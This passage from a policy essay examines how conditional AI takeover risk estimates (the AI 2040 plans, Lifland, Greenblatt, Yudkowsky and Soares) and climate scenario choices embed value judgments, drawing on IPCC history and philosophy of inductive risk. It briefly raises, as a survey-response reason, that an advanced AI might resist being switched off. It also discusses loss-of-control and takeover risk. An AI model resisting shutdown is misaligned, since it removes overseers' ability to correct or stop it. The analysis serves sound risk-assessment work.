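Unusually, these forecasters published both conditional risks and scenario weights, so a reader can try to calculate the overall risk. Any weights within their ranges that add up to 100% give a takeover risk between about 56% and 65%. Their disagreement about politics therefore changes the total by less than 10 points, while the gap between the best and worst plans is 47 points. The conditional risks imply that a president could more than halve the risk by switching from Plan D to Plan A, but someone who heard only "about 60%" might well conclude that people have little control over the outcome.

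The calculation is rough. It leaves out futures outside the five plans, such as Plan S, an indefinite halt counted under "other". It also combines Lifland's views on risk with his colleagues' views on politics. Lifland's risk estimates are medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, but the rule for overall estimates requires averages. A plan that usually goes well but occasionally goes terribly could have a low median risk and a much higher average.

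The estimate also depends on what "attempted" means. If it covers an American offer that China rejects, the 28% already includes the chance of rejection. If it covers only cases in which China agrees, the president must account for that chance separately. For illustration, if China has a 50% chance of accepting and rejection leads to Plan C, the risk after an offer is 44%, the average of 28% and 60%. That is still well below 75%, but it is a much weaker argument for making the offer than 28% would be.

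The plans may also overlap. In an interview published with a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's executive director, says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A government that followed this advice would begin with something like Plan C+ and, if China agreed, end up with something like Plan A. The five authors can give odds that add up properly only if they agree on which plan this sequence counts under.

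Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The ranking is easier to defend than the numbers. If alignment is harder than he thinks, every risk in the table should rise, but more time for safety work would probably still help. The ranking is most likely to be wrong if Plan A carries a danger that the other plans don't, such as a treaty that collapses after years of secret cheating.

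Lifland's risk estimates are higher than Greenblatt's. Both call an internationally agreed slowdown Plan A, but Lifland puts the risk under it at 28% and Greenblatt at 7%. Lifland's plan allows only about six years and Greenblatt's allows ten. Lifland gives 75% for a race in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, while Greenblatt gives 75% only when they make almost no safety effort. Different assumptions explain part of the gap, but Lifland also seems more pessimistic about the technology.

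It is hard to say whose judgment deserves more trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. That is a good reason to take his forecasts about next year's AI systems seriously, but much weaker evidence that he can predict how a ten-year treaty would turn out, since no forecaster has a track record on anything like that.

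The plans in *AI 2040* differ mainly in how the United States responds. When the Centre for Future Generations began its own scenario work, it initially listed 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million combinations. Any short list of plans leaves nearly all of these combinations to the private judgment of whoever is estimating the risk.

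### Progress without restraint

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability often don't state what they assume about government policy. The AI Futures Project recently admitted that its own forecasts had been unclear. Its supplementary material implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed none. From 2026, its timelines are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters think this is more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various slowdowns.

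The main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the project's methods starts from how much AI already speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He expects the automated coder to arrive when programming is 20 times faster than normal. The gain would have to grow from 1 times normal speed to 19 times, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. A law that capped the computing power for AI research would break the trend this calculation depends on, so anyone using the method has to make an assumption about such laws, even if only that there won't be any.

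Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered these from the 70% and nearly 90% that the project's model produced, because he thought the model was too confident. Neither pair includes the chance that governments intervene. If he thought they had a 25% chance of slowing AI down, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of an automated coder by 2030 to 20%, his overall estimate for that date would be 50%. (The 25% and 20% are invented.)

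If Halstead's 60% is right, a reader can conclude without forecasting politics that the overall probability of an automated coder by January 2030 is at most 60%, because no policy can make progress faster than is feasible. An estimate for an extreme scenario gives a limit like this, but an estimate for a middling scenario such as "voluntary safeguards" doesn't, because people could do better or worse.

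Even with this condition, the forecasts depend on some human choices. The forecasters still have to estimate how much money companies will invest in data centres, and Halstead says he expects more investment than the model assumes. "As fast as is technically feasible" therefore means something like "with no deliberate slowdown, and with the investment we expect". If investors spent less, they could delay the automated coder without any government acting. The project has also changed its model so it can predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. It could use this to publish timelines that assume such policies alongside the unrestricted ones.

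Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, humans will almost certainly go extinct. They don't claim that extinction is almost certain overall, because they hope governments will ban the technology before anyone builds it. Someone who fully accepts their argument but expects such a ban to succeed could still put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%.

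A near-certain conditional claim is stronger than it looks when its condition is broad. "Anyone builds it" covers careful builders as well as reckless ones. Suppose the average risk across all of them is 99% (an invented figure, since the argument doesn't depend on an exact one). Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the builder is careful, the risk with a careful builder must be at least 90%, or the average would be lower. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore think that the builder's caution makes very little difference, and that almost the only useful decision is whether to build. On Lifland's figures, by contrast, how people build AI changes the risk from 75% to 28%.

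They may disagree less than these numbers suggest, because the book's condition includes today's methods, and Plan A is meant to give researchers enough time to replace them. Astral Codex Ten describes a best case in which researchers abandon present systems for a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety they can prove. If that worked, the book's condition would not apply to superintelligence built under Plan A. The disagreement would then be about how likely researchers are to find such methods in time, and whether they would know if they had failed.

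### Figures with no stated condition

Most of the best-known estimates include no stated assumptions about policy. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20% and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives no figure but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Conditional estimates make these figures a little easier to interpret. A person's overall estimate must lie between their lowest and highest conditional risks. Musk's 20% is below every risk in Lifland's table, so their estimates can't differ only because they expect governments to follow different plans. Musk must think AI is less dangerous under at least one plan than Lifland does, or expect a future outside the table, or mean something different by doom. His 20% is within Greenblatt's range of 7% to 75%,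 so he and Greenblatt could agree about the risk under every plan. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is above both ranges.

Surveys can have the same gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to a large survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. According to Axios's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. This finding is about current AI, so it gives no probability for what would follow from any future policy.

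Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI to find out why experts' estimates differ so much. He found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those least worried about catastrophe also tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety. The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

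Field's questions also made it hard to find political explanations. He asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI means AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. None of the nine mentions governments, treaties or regulation. One does involve human conduct, and about 35% agreed with it: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." But someone might disagree because she thinks an advanced system would resist or that a company would refuse to switch off a profitable product, and the answers don't distinguish these reasons. Field could have separated them by asking each person to estimate the risk of catastrophe twice, once if governments required companies to shut down any system that misbehaved and once if governments left the decision to the companies.

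## The value judgments in choosing and describing scenarios

Before experts can estimate the risk under two policies, someone has to choose and describe the policies. Scenario authors decide which futures to include, which one to use as the baseline, what to treat as feasible, whose costs to count, which outcomes to report and what to call each scenario. These decisions depend partly on their values, and can favour some readers over others even if the experts' probabilities are all sound.

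### Which futures make the list

In 2007 climate researchers met to choose pathways for the IPCC's next assessment. They wanted one with very low emissions but disagreed about whether its forcing should be 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre (Beck and Mahony, 2018, *The politics of anticipation*). Only one modelling group had produced the lower pathway, so it was hard to call it representative of the research. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, because governments would not see that future or the policies that might lead to it.

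The IPCC eventually accepted the lower pathway, which then served as evidence that the world could still limit warming to 2°C. Beck and Mahony think it helped governments justify the temperature goal they adopted in Paris in 2015. Neither including nor omitting the pathway was neutral, because including it suited governments that wanted strict targets and omitting it would have suited anyone who wanted to argue that 2°C was already out of reach.

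People who write AI scenarios face a similar choice about a halt to development. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about business as usual and about "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, and few people would picture a global halt under either description. *AI 2040* counts an indefinite halt under "other". A minister who reads only these figures can't compare a halt with her other options, and she might wrongly assume that the experts had considered and rejected it.

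Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a halt the first of their four scenarios. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, and they say they favour a halt. The table gives their ratings of four risks in each scenario. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

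| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little government intervention, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
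| Threat of Sabotage: rival countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column, so readers will rank it first or joint first however they weigh the four risks. They could rank it lower only if they cared about something that isn't rated. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt but don't rate them. Someone with a disease that better AI might help to cure would probably want them rated.

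Barnett and Scher also list difficulty of implementation as a drawback of a halt. But they say their ratings follow mainly from the general description of each scenario, so the "low" ratings apply to a halt that works. The table has no row for a halt that some countries secretly break.

### The baseline and how it ages

The baseline tends to get more attention than the other scenarios because people measure policies against it. *Learning from global emissions scenarios* (O'Neill and Nakicenovic, 2008) reports that the IPCC presented an early set of six scenarios as alternatives, none of them the most likely, but most users adopted the central one, IS92a, as "business as usual" and used it alone. The next set was designed to prevent this by including no path that looked central. Later researchers treated RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, much as earlier users had treated IS92a.

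The baseline also affects how expensive a policy appears, because a country that starts from high emissions has more to cut. O'Neill and Nakicenovic discuss 31 scenarios that stabilised carbon dioxide at the same concentration. The estimated costs ranged from nothing to 3.5% of GDP and were strongly related to the baseline. Readers can't always find out which baseline a study used. An opponent of climate policy could therefore choose a high-emissions baseline and quote a large cost without miscalculating.

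In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, brought back its Current Policies Scenario as a baseline. IISD, a sustainability think tank, explains that this scenario counts only policies already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario also counts some that governments have announced but not adopted. A third scenario works back from net zero emissions in 2050. The IEA had last published the Current Policies Scenario in 2019, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that welcomed its return. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the IEA brought it back after pressure from the Trump administration.

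Companies have reason to prefer one baseline or the other. Under stated policies, the IEA projects that solar power will grow by 344% by 2035, which would help a solar company attract investors. Under current policies, it projects that oil use will reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050, a more useful figure for an oil company.

The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* reasonably objects that the IEA's outlook from the previous year had no scenario in which the world continued on its existing path. Anyone who doubts that governments will keep their promises needs such a scenario. But assuming that governments will leave their energy policies unchanged for 25 years isn't obviously more realistic than assuming they will do what they have announced. Both of the IEA's critics also call its scenarios forecasts, although the IEA says in *Context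 and scenario design* that none of them is.

"Business as usual" is just as ambiguous for AI. Saeri and colleagues' experts answered in late 2025, when Anthropic was still committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

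An expert who had imagined companies keeping their commitments would now need to raise her baseline estimate, while one who had expected competition to weaken those commitments would already have accounted for the change. The survey's definition, under which companies carry on as they are, fits the first expert's interpretation better, but "business as usual" often means that current trends continue, which fits the second's.

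Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if companies keep their 2025 commitments, 18% if they drop them, and 10% under a proposed law that would bind them all (invented figures). The same law lowers the risk by 5 points if the baseline assumes companies keep their commitments, and by 8 points if it assumes they drop them. Companies that dropped their commitments and later restored them could claim credit for a 3-point reduction, even though the risk would only have returned to 15%.

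Authors can reduce this problem by dating the baseline and listing the commitments it assumes, so that readers can at least see which assumptions are out of date. The newest climate pathways do this in part, since their Medium pathway fixes policies at 2025.

### What counts as feasible

The 2.6 pathway relied heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage: growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Nobody had tested this at close to the scale the pathway required. A special committee checked the assumptions and calculations, and other modelling teams reproduced the result. The committee acknowledged that the pathway's technical and institutional requirements would be very hard to meet. The pathway was "feasible" in the sense that a model could reach the target if the assumptions held.

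According to Beck and Mahony, a few scenarios meet the 2°C goal with little or no carbon removal, but they cost much more. Modellers therefore had a choice between very fast emissions cuts now and an enormous new carbon removal industry later, both of which were unlikely. Most pathways relied on carbon removal, which leaves more of the work to future generations and less to today's high-emitting countries.

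Anderson and Peters (2016) warn in *The trouble with negative emissions* that if society relies on negative emissions technologies and they fail, it will be stuck with high temperatures. They call the technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" (quoted in Magill 2016). Peters adds that carbon removal is very attractive to fossil fuel companies because they can keep producing while future generations do the work of cutting emissions (statement reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor, *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, 2016).

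Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) describes a letter in reply that compared carbon removal to a life preserver thrown to someone who is drowning. The comparison is a good argument for developing the technology, since a life preserver is worth throwing even if it may not work. It is a weaker argument for assuming success in a scenario, because people who count on a rescue may take more risks. Some removal now looks hard to avoid. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is now wide support for deploying new removal technologies alongside rapid cuts in emissions.

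Pathways that assume removal also treat its success as a choice, although governments can only choose whether to pay for it. Suppose a set of policies would give a 66% chance of staying below 2°C if removal works and a 10% chance if it fails, and that the two cases are equally likely (invented figures). The policies then give a 38% chance overall. The 66% applies if emissions follow the pathway, but a government deciding whether to adopt the policies needs the 38%.

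Saeri and colleagues leave each expert to decide what is "pragmatic and cost-effective". Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point (invented figures). If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the safeguard saves 10,000 lives on average, at $5 million each. If it would kill all eight billion, the safeguard saves 80 million, at $625 each. An expert who fears extinction could consider even extremely expensive restrictions cost-effective, and so would picture stronger safeguards than a less worried colleague.

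Whether something is pragmatic also depends on the exact proposal. Barnett and Scher concede that there is not enough political will for a halt today. They mainly ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring of specialised chips that would let governments impose a halt later. Someone who dismisses a halt as unrealistic might still support building the means to impose one.

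### Whose costs count

Models used for climate scenarios mostly calculate the cheapest way to meet a target or the way to maximize economic welfare. Pachauri and colleagues, many of whom build or use such models, accept that choosing either aim is a value judgment. So is the choice of discount rate, which determines how much a future cost counts compared with the same cost today.

Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs $100 now, while removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300 (invented prices). At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future cost counts as about $26 today, so a cost-minimising model will show waiting as the better choice. At 1% it counts as about $182, and the better choice is to cut emissions now. Waiting is cheaper at any rate above about 2.2%. The technology is the same in both cases, but at the higher rate people 50 years from now pay $300 so that people today can save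 $100.

Costs also fall unevenly between countries. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. In all of them, today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050. Developed countries in these scenarios also use more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than developing countries do, and remove less carbon. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate justice and equitable futures* (2025) calls the futures in these pathways unacceptable because they restrict the well-being of most of the world's people.

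Minimising costs can produce this result without anyone intending it. Suppose cutting a tonne costs $40 in a country with an average income of $2,000 and $60 in a country with an average income of $50,000 (invented figures). The model makes the cut in the poorer country. If it instead weighted each dollar in inverse proportion to the payer's income, the $40 would count as much as $1,000 paid in the richer country, so the model would make the cut there.

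Modellers can reply that where a cut happens is a separate question from who pays. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* says that the IPCC's pathways don't specify who should finance them, and derives each region's fair contribution afterwards. In the example, the richer country could pay the poorer one $50 to make the cut, which would leave both $10 better off than if the cut were made in the richer country and the poorer one received nothing.

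This answer works only if the payment happens. Pachauri and colleagues report that such transfers face political opposition and could range from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions. If a pathway is supposed to be fair because of the payments, the scenario should include them. Money also wouldn't remove every inequality that Kanitkar and colleagues identify, since people in the poorer country could still use much less energy.

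A single scenario with persistent inequality might simply describe a likely future. In fact, Pachauri and colleagues note that income inequality in the widely used "middle-of-the-road" storyline falls about twice as fast as it has recently. The criticism is more persuasive against the whole set of 556 scenarios, because a government looking for an equal future would not find one among them.

"Cost-effective" raises the same question for AI safeguards. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to the risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, including $200 million to the company itself (invented figures). The safeguard is cost-effective for society but not for the company. Experts who took the company's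 point of view would leave it out of the scenario.

### Outcomes and names

Saeri and colleagues count "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic. Barnett and Scher also treat lock-in as one of their core risks, and the ratings reflect this. A successful US National Project might force other countries to accept an American-led international regime. An American who trusts that regime might think safety justifies it, while someone in China might regard the regime itself as a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that governments could abuse an off switch too, though they think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that danger.

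The definition of catastrophe can change which policy ranks as safer. Suppose a powerful treaty body would leave a 3% risk of extinction and a 12% risk of permanent dictatorship, while looser controls would leave risks of 8% and 4%. These figures are invented, and the two outcomes cannot both happen. The treaty body is better if only extinction counts (3% against 8%) but worse if both outcomes count equally (15% against 12%). More generally, it is better as long as permanent dictatorship is less than five-eighths as bad as extinction. Reporting the two risks separately lets readers decide how to weigh them.

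Studies can leave some outcomes out of the results that readers see. Saeri and colleagues' scale of harms did not directly include harm to animals or AI systems. The researchers asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems but left the results out of their main charts, partly because experts found it hard to apply a scale designed for people. That is a defensible reason to omit an unreliable number, but readers could mistake the omission for a finding that the risk is small.

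The choice of threshold also matters. With pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but all 24 have at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could report either fact, and the second sounds much worse. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level with no objective status, but say many risk-management frameworks would treat a five-year risk that high as intolerable.

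Names can make a scenario more or less attractive before anyone reads the description. "Pragmatic" is a compliment, so an expert may hesitate to include a measure she supports if she knows others consider it extreme. "Off Switch" suggests a simple device, though Barnett and Scher mean a worldwide system of monitoring and enforcement. Their "Threat of Sabotage" resembles a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that sounds more like an established form of deterrence.

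The same name can also refer to different things. In a set of scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek, described in a review of scenario methods by the AI research group Convergence Analysis, "business as usual" is the alternative to human-level AI arriving in about 5 or 20 years. The name describes the technology there, but in the survey by Saeri and colleagues it describes what people do about the technology. Researchers could measure how much names matter by giving two groups of experts the same description under different names.

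### The argument from inductive risk

Some philosophers argue that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they are only assessing evidence. Richard Rudner made the case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner says that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence to conclude that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

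Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. One of its examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. If a pathologist counts doubtful cases as tumours, regulators may impose unnecessary costs on industry. If doubtful cases aren't counted, regulators may allow a dangerous chemical. The pathologist has to choose how to treat those cases before anyone calculates a result.

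A scenario author makes a similar decision when she labels a pathway feasible. If she thinks wrongly excluding a workable pathway is nine times as bad as wrongly including an unworkable one, she should minimise the expected harm by including any pathway with more than a 10% chance of working. If she thinks the reverse, she should require more than 90%. She might apply the 90% threshold to carbon removal because she worries it will become an excuse for delay, and the 10% threshold to a halt on AI because she doesn't want governments to overlook it. She could defend using both thresholds, but she should tell her readers that she has done so.

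Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. On this view, an author should give a halt a 15% chance of working (an invented figure) instead of calling it feasible or infeasible. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the evidence supports that probability. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because readers learn more from a stated probability than from the word "feasible". But authors who follow it must still choose scenarios, since a survey or a set of model runs can include only a few.

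In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas thinks values can legitimately affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but can't take the place of evidence. On this view, an author's dislike of treaties doesn't justify labeling one unworkable. Douglas does allow values to guide the choice of what to study.

This distinction applies to the 2.6 pathway. Wanting to give governments an ambitious option was a good reason to study the pathway, but it was not evidence that large-scale carbon removal would work. The modellers who first produced it regarded it as exploratory and had doubts about its feasibility. People later mistook its inclusion in an official set for a sign that it was achievable. An assessment of AI could include a halt for the same reason, as long as it also gives an estimate of how likely the halt is to hold.

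### Neutrality by mapping alternatives

Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch offer a different response in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They accept that facts and values are entangled in policy research, but argue that experts should act like mapmakers rather than recommend a policy. Experts would lay out several pathways that reflect different goals and values, and describe the costs, benefits and side effects of each. The public may then revise its goals as well as its methods. For example, people who support a temperature limit might change their minds after learning how much farmland meeting it would require.

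This gives authors a practical way to avoid taking sides among the pathways they present, but they still have to decide which pathways to include. The study by Kanitkar and colleagues covers 556 scenarios, and every one carries present inequalities forward to 2050. A median of such scenarios can't represent a kind of future that no one has tried to model. Kanitkar and colleagues suggest that readers could learn more from outliers and from differences between models than from the medians and ranges the IPCC reports.

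Edenhofer and Kowarsch could reply that a poor map should be improved. That is fair, but no map can include every alternative, and each addition takes time and attention from the others. Beck and Mahony also object that an official body affects which futures people consider possible. They argue that the IPCC should therefore take responsibility for the political effects of its pathways instead of claiming to be neutral.

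Mapping alternatives is perhaps best understood as requiring authors to treat the scenarios they include fairly. They can do this while openly preferring one. Barnett and Scher call three of their four scenarios reckless, but they also list points in favour of each and suggest research that would make it safer. Readers who know which scenario Barnett and Scher prefer can check whether that preference has affected the ratings. The preference may be harder to notice in a word such as "pragmatic".

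### Procedures for choosing scenarios

One remedy is to involve more people in designing the scenarios. Pachauri and colleagues say that the groups who build climate scenarios are mostly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that their own team mostly works at well-resourced institutions in richer countries. They propose community advisory boards and want people from underrepresented regions to help design scenarios rather than only comment on finished drafts. Someone from a country where many homes lack electricity might insist on a scenario in which energy use there rises quickly.

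But the most powerful participants may have the most influence. European governments wanted a very low emissions pathway in 2007, the US government wanted a current-policies scenario in 2025, and both got what they wanted. Each scenario arguably gave readers a future worth considering, so political pressure doesn't prove that a scenario is bad. But these cases show that an open process can favour whoever can apply pressure. In AI, that is likely to include the leading developers, who also have much of the information that scenario authors need.

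A panel could limit this influence by giving outsiders a say in the list of scenarios and outcomes but not in the probabilities. Members of the public can ask the panel to include a halt as a scenario, or concentrated power as an outcome, without the technical knowledge they would need to estimate the risks.

Authors could also publish their reasons for leaving scenarios out. For its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC based its analysis of global mitigation pathways on 1,202 of the 2,425 scenarios that researchers submitted. Third World Network's *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) objects that the IPCC's authors chose the selection criteria, so the remaining scenarios don't represent the research as a whole. Some of the excluded scenarios may have contained errors, so excluding half of the submissions isn't necessarily biased, but readers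 can judge this only if they know which test each scenario failed.

A report might leave out a global halt because its writers think governments are very unlikely to agree to one, which is a political forecast that readers can reject. It might also leave one out because its sponsor asked only about domestic policy, in which case the omission is no evidence about whether a halt would work. Publishing such reasons takes little effort and would prevent many misunderstandings, though writers can't explain why they omitted a scenario they never thought of.

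Rival sets of scenarios can fill some of those gaps. Convergence Analysis compares several for AI and finds that they divide up the future very differently. Anthropic has used three scenarios based on how difficult it is to make AI safe. Kyle Kilian and colleagues began with 14 factors that could combine in more than 15 million ways, then used expert forecasts to reduce these combinations to four scenarios. Their method is systematic, but it favours futures that experts already expect. A separate group could look for plausible futures that the experts had neglected.

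Rival sets of scenarios are hard to compare if they use different periods, outcomes and definitions. Each group could keep its own scenarios but also estimate the risk for two or three shared ones, such as a baseline set at a stated date and a halt to AI development with specified enforcement. If the groups' estimates for the shared scenarios differed, readers would know that the groups disagreed about more than which scenarios to consider.

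*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes that governments require AI companies to have plans for every scenario on an official list, such as different speeds of AI progress. It identifies eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, including that AI abilities improve without large jumps and that people can tell when a system has become dangerous. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

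A law requiring companies to plan for an official list of scenarios would make them prepare for futures they might prefer to ignore. It would also give them a reason to lobby against including any scenario that would be expensive to plan for, and they might not prepare at all for scenarios left off the list. The officials who wrote the list would therefore need to publish their reasons for each exclusion and revise the list when circumstances changed.

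## The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Turning conditional likelihoods into an overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether experts should supply these probabilities, and anyone who publishes AI scenarios faces the same question. The argument started with the emissions scenarios in the IPCC's 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*.

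### Forty scenarios and no best guess

Six modelling groups produced 40 scenarios from four storylines, none of which includes new policies to limit climate change. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) explains that the storylines differ mainly in how integrated the world becomes and how people balance economic growth against the environment. A1, for example, is an integrated world with very rapid growth, while A2 is a divided world with a large population and slower technological change. Across the scenarios, annual CO2 emissions in 2100 range from below their 2000 level to about five times that level. The IPCC combined 35 of the scenarios with uncertainty about how the climate responds, and projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century.

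The IPCC gave no probability for any scenario. It said none was a "best guess", cautioned users against constructing a central one, and recommended using at least six. It also warned them not to infer probabilities from the number of published studies that reach a given figure. Many researchers had used the earlier scenario IS92a as a reference, so their results could cluster around it even if it was not especially likely.

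The IPCC called all the scenarios "equally sound", which is easy to misread as "equally likely". In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave every scenario the same probability to produce a probabilistic forecast of warming. People often defend equal weights as the natural choice for someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another. But the results depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC's summary splits A1 into three groups by main energy source and treats each of the other three storylines as a single group. Equal weights for the six groups give A1 a 50% chance, while equal weights for the four storylines give it 25%. An IPCC session in Kathmandu in March 2000 had merged A1's coal group with its oil and gas group. Without that merger there would have been seven groups, and A1 would have had a 57% chance. The merger was a decision about presentation and should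 not have affected anyone's view of how likely an A1 world was.

### The exchange of 2001

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the lack of probabilities. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that we have to assess how likely global warming is in order to combat it. He developed the case in a second paper a year later, and Mort Webster and colleagues added to it. Their argument has three premises:

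1. People who act on projections need to know how likely the outcomes are. Schneider pointed out that it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is.
2. If experts publish scenarios without probabilities, users will supply their own.
3. Experts would do this better than users would. Webster and colleagues noted that researchers have developed ways to control the known biases in expert judgment.

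Schneider concluded that experts should publish probabilities for the scenarios.

The first premise is plausible for many practical decisions. Suppose a sea wall has a 40% chance of failing this century on a very high emissions pathway and a 5% chance on any other (invented figures). The overall chance of failure is 5.7% if the very high pathway has a 2% chance, and 12% if that pathway has a 20% chance. An engineer who has to choose one height for the wall will find it hard to avoid judging how likely the very high pathway is.

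Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic replied two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic was the first-named author of the IPCC's scenario report. According to O'Neill, the two thought that assigning the probabilities would be both infeasible and inappropriate.

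They thought it infeasible because emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology, farming practices, diets and much else, and because these factors affect one another. To see how quickly the task grows, suppose each of those five factors can be high, medium or low. If they were independent, experts would need to supply only 10 probabilities, two for each factor. If they are not, each of the 243 combinations needs its own probability, and experts would have to supply 242 of them. (They could work out the last one, because the total must be 100%.)

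Grubler and Nakicenovic also held that human choices differ from physical quantities. Scientists can use observations of past warming to narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity, but they have no record of earlier centuries in which governments faced the same decisions about fossil fuels. Governments can also respond to a forecast of their own conduct by changing it, which the climate cannot do. They therefore thought probabilities would mislead by encouraging a "dismissal of uncertainty in favour of spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion".

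The argument from complexity shows that the task is difficult but not that it is impossible. Experts can judge total emissions directly instead of building a probability up from its parts, although this makes their reasoning harder for others to check. The contrast with physical quantities is also less decisive if a probability is a degree of belief, because a person can then have one about a government's decision as well as about climate sensitivity. Her evidence about the government will usually be worse, which is a reason to spread her probability widely rather than refuse to give one.

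The worry that the numbers would mislead is harder to dismiss. A figure of 7% looks the same whether an expert derived it from thousands of observations or guessed. But if Schneider was right about users, they will rely on their own guesses when experts give no numbers, and nobody will have examined those guesses. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an expert's poor estimate does more harm than a user's.

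In its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) reported both positions and called the weighting of futures "a matter of considerable debate". It cited work by Grubler and Nakicenovic and by Robert Lempert, who helped develop RAND's robust decision methods. Those methods partly answer Schneider's first premise, because some decisions don't need weights. If a city can cheaply build foundations strong enough for a taller sea wall, it can wait to see how emissions change before deciding whether to raise the wall. The approach is less helpful if the city has to choose the final height now.

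### Probabilities within a storyline

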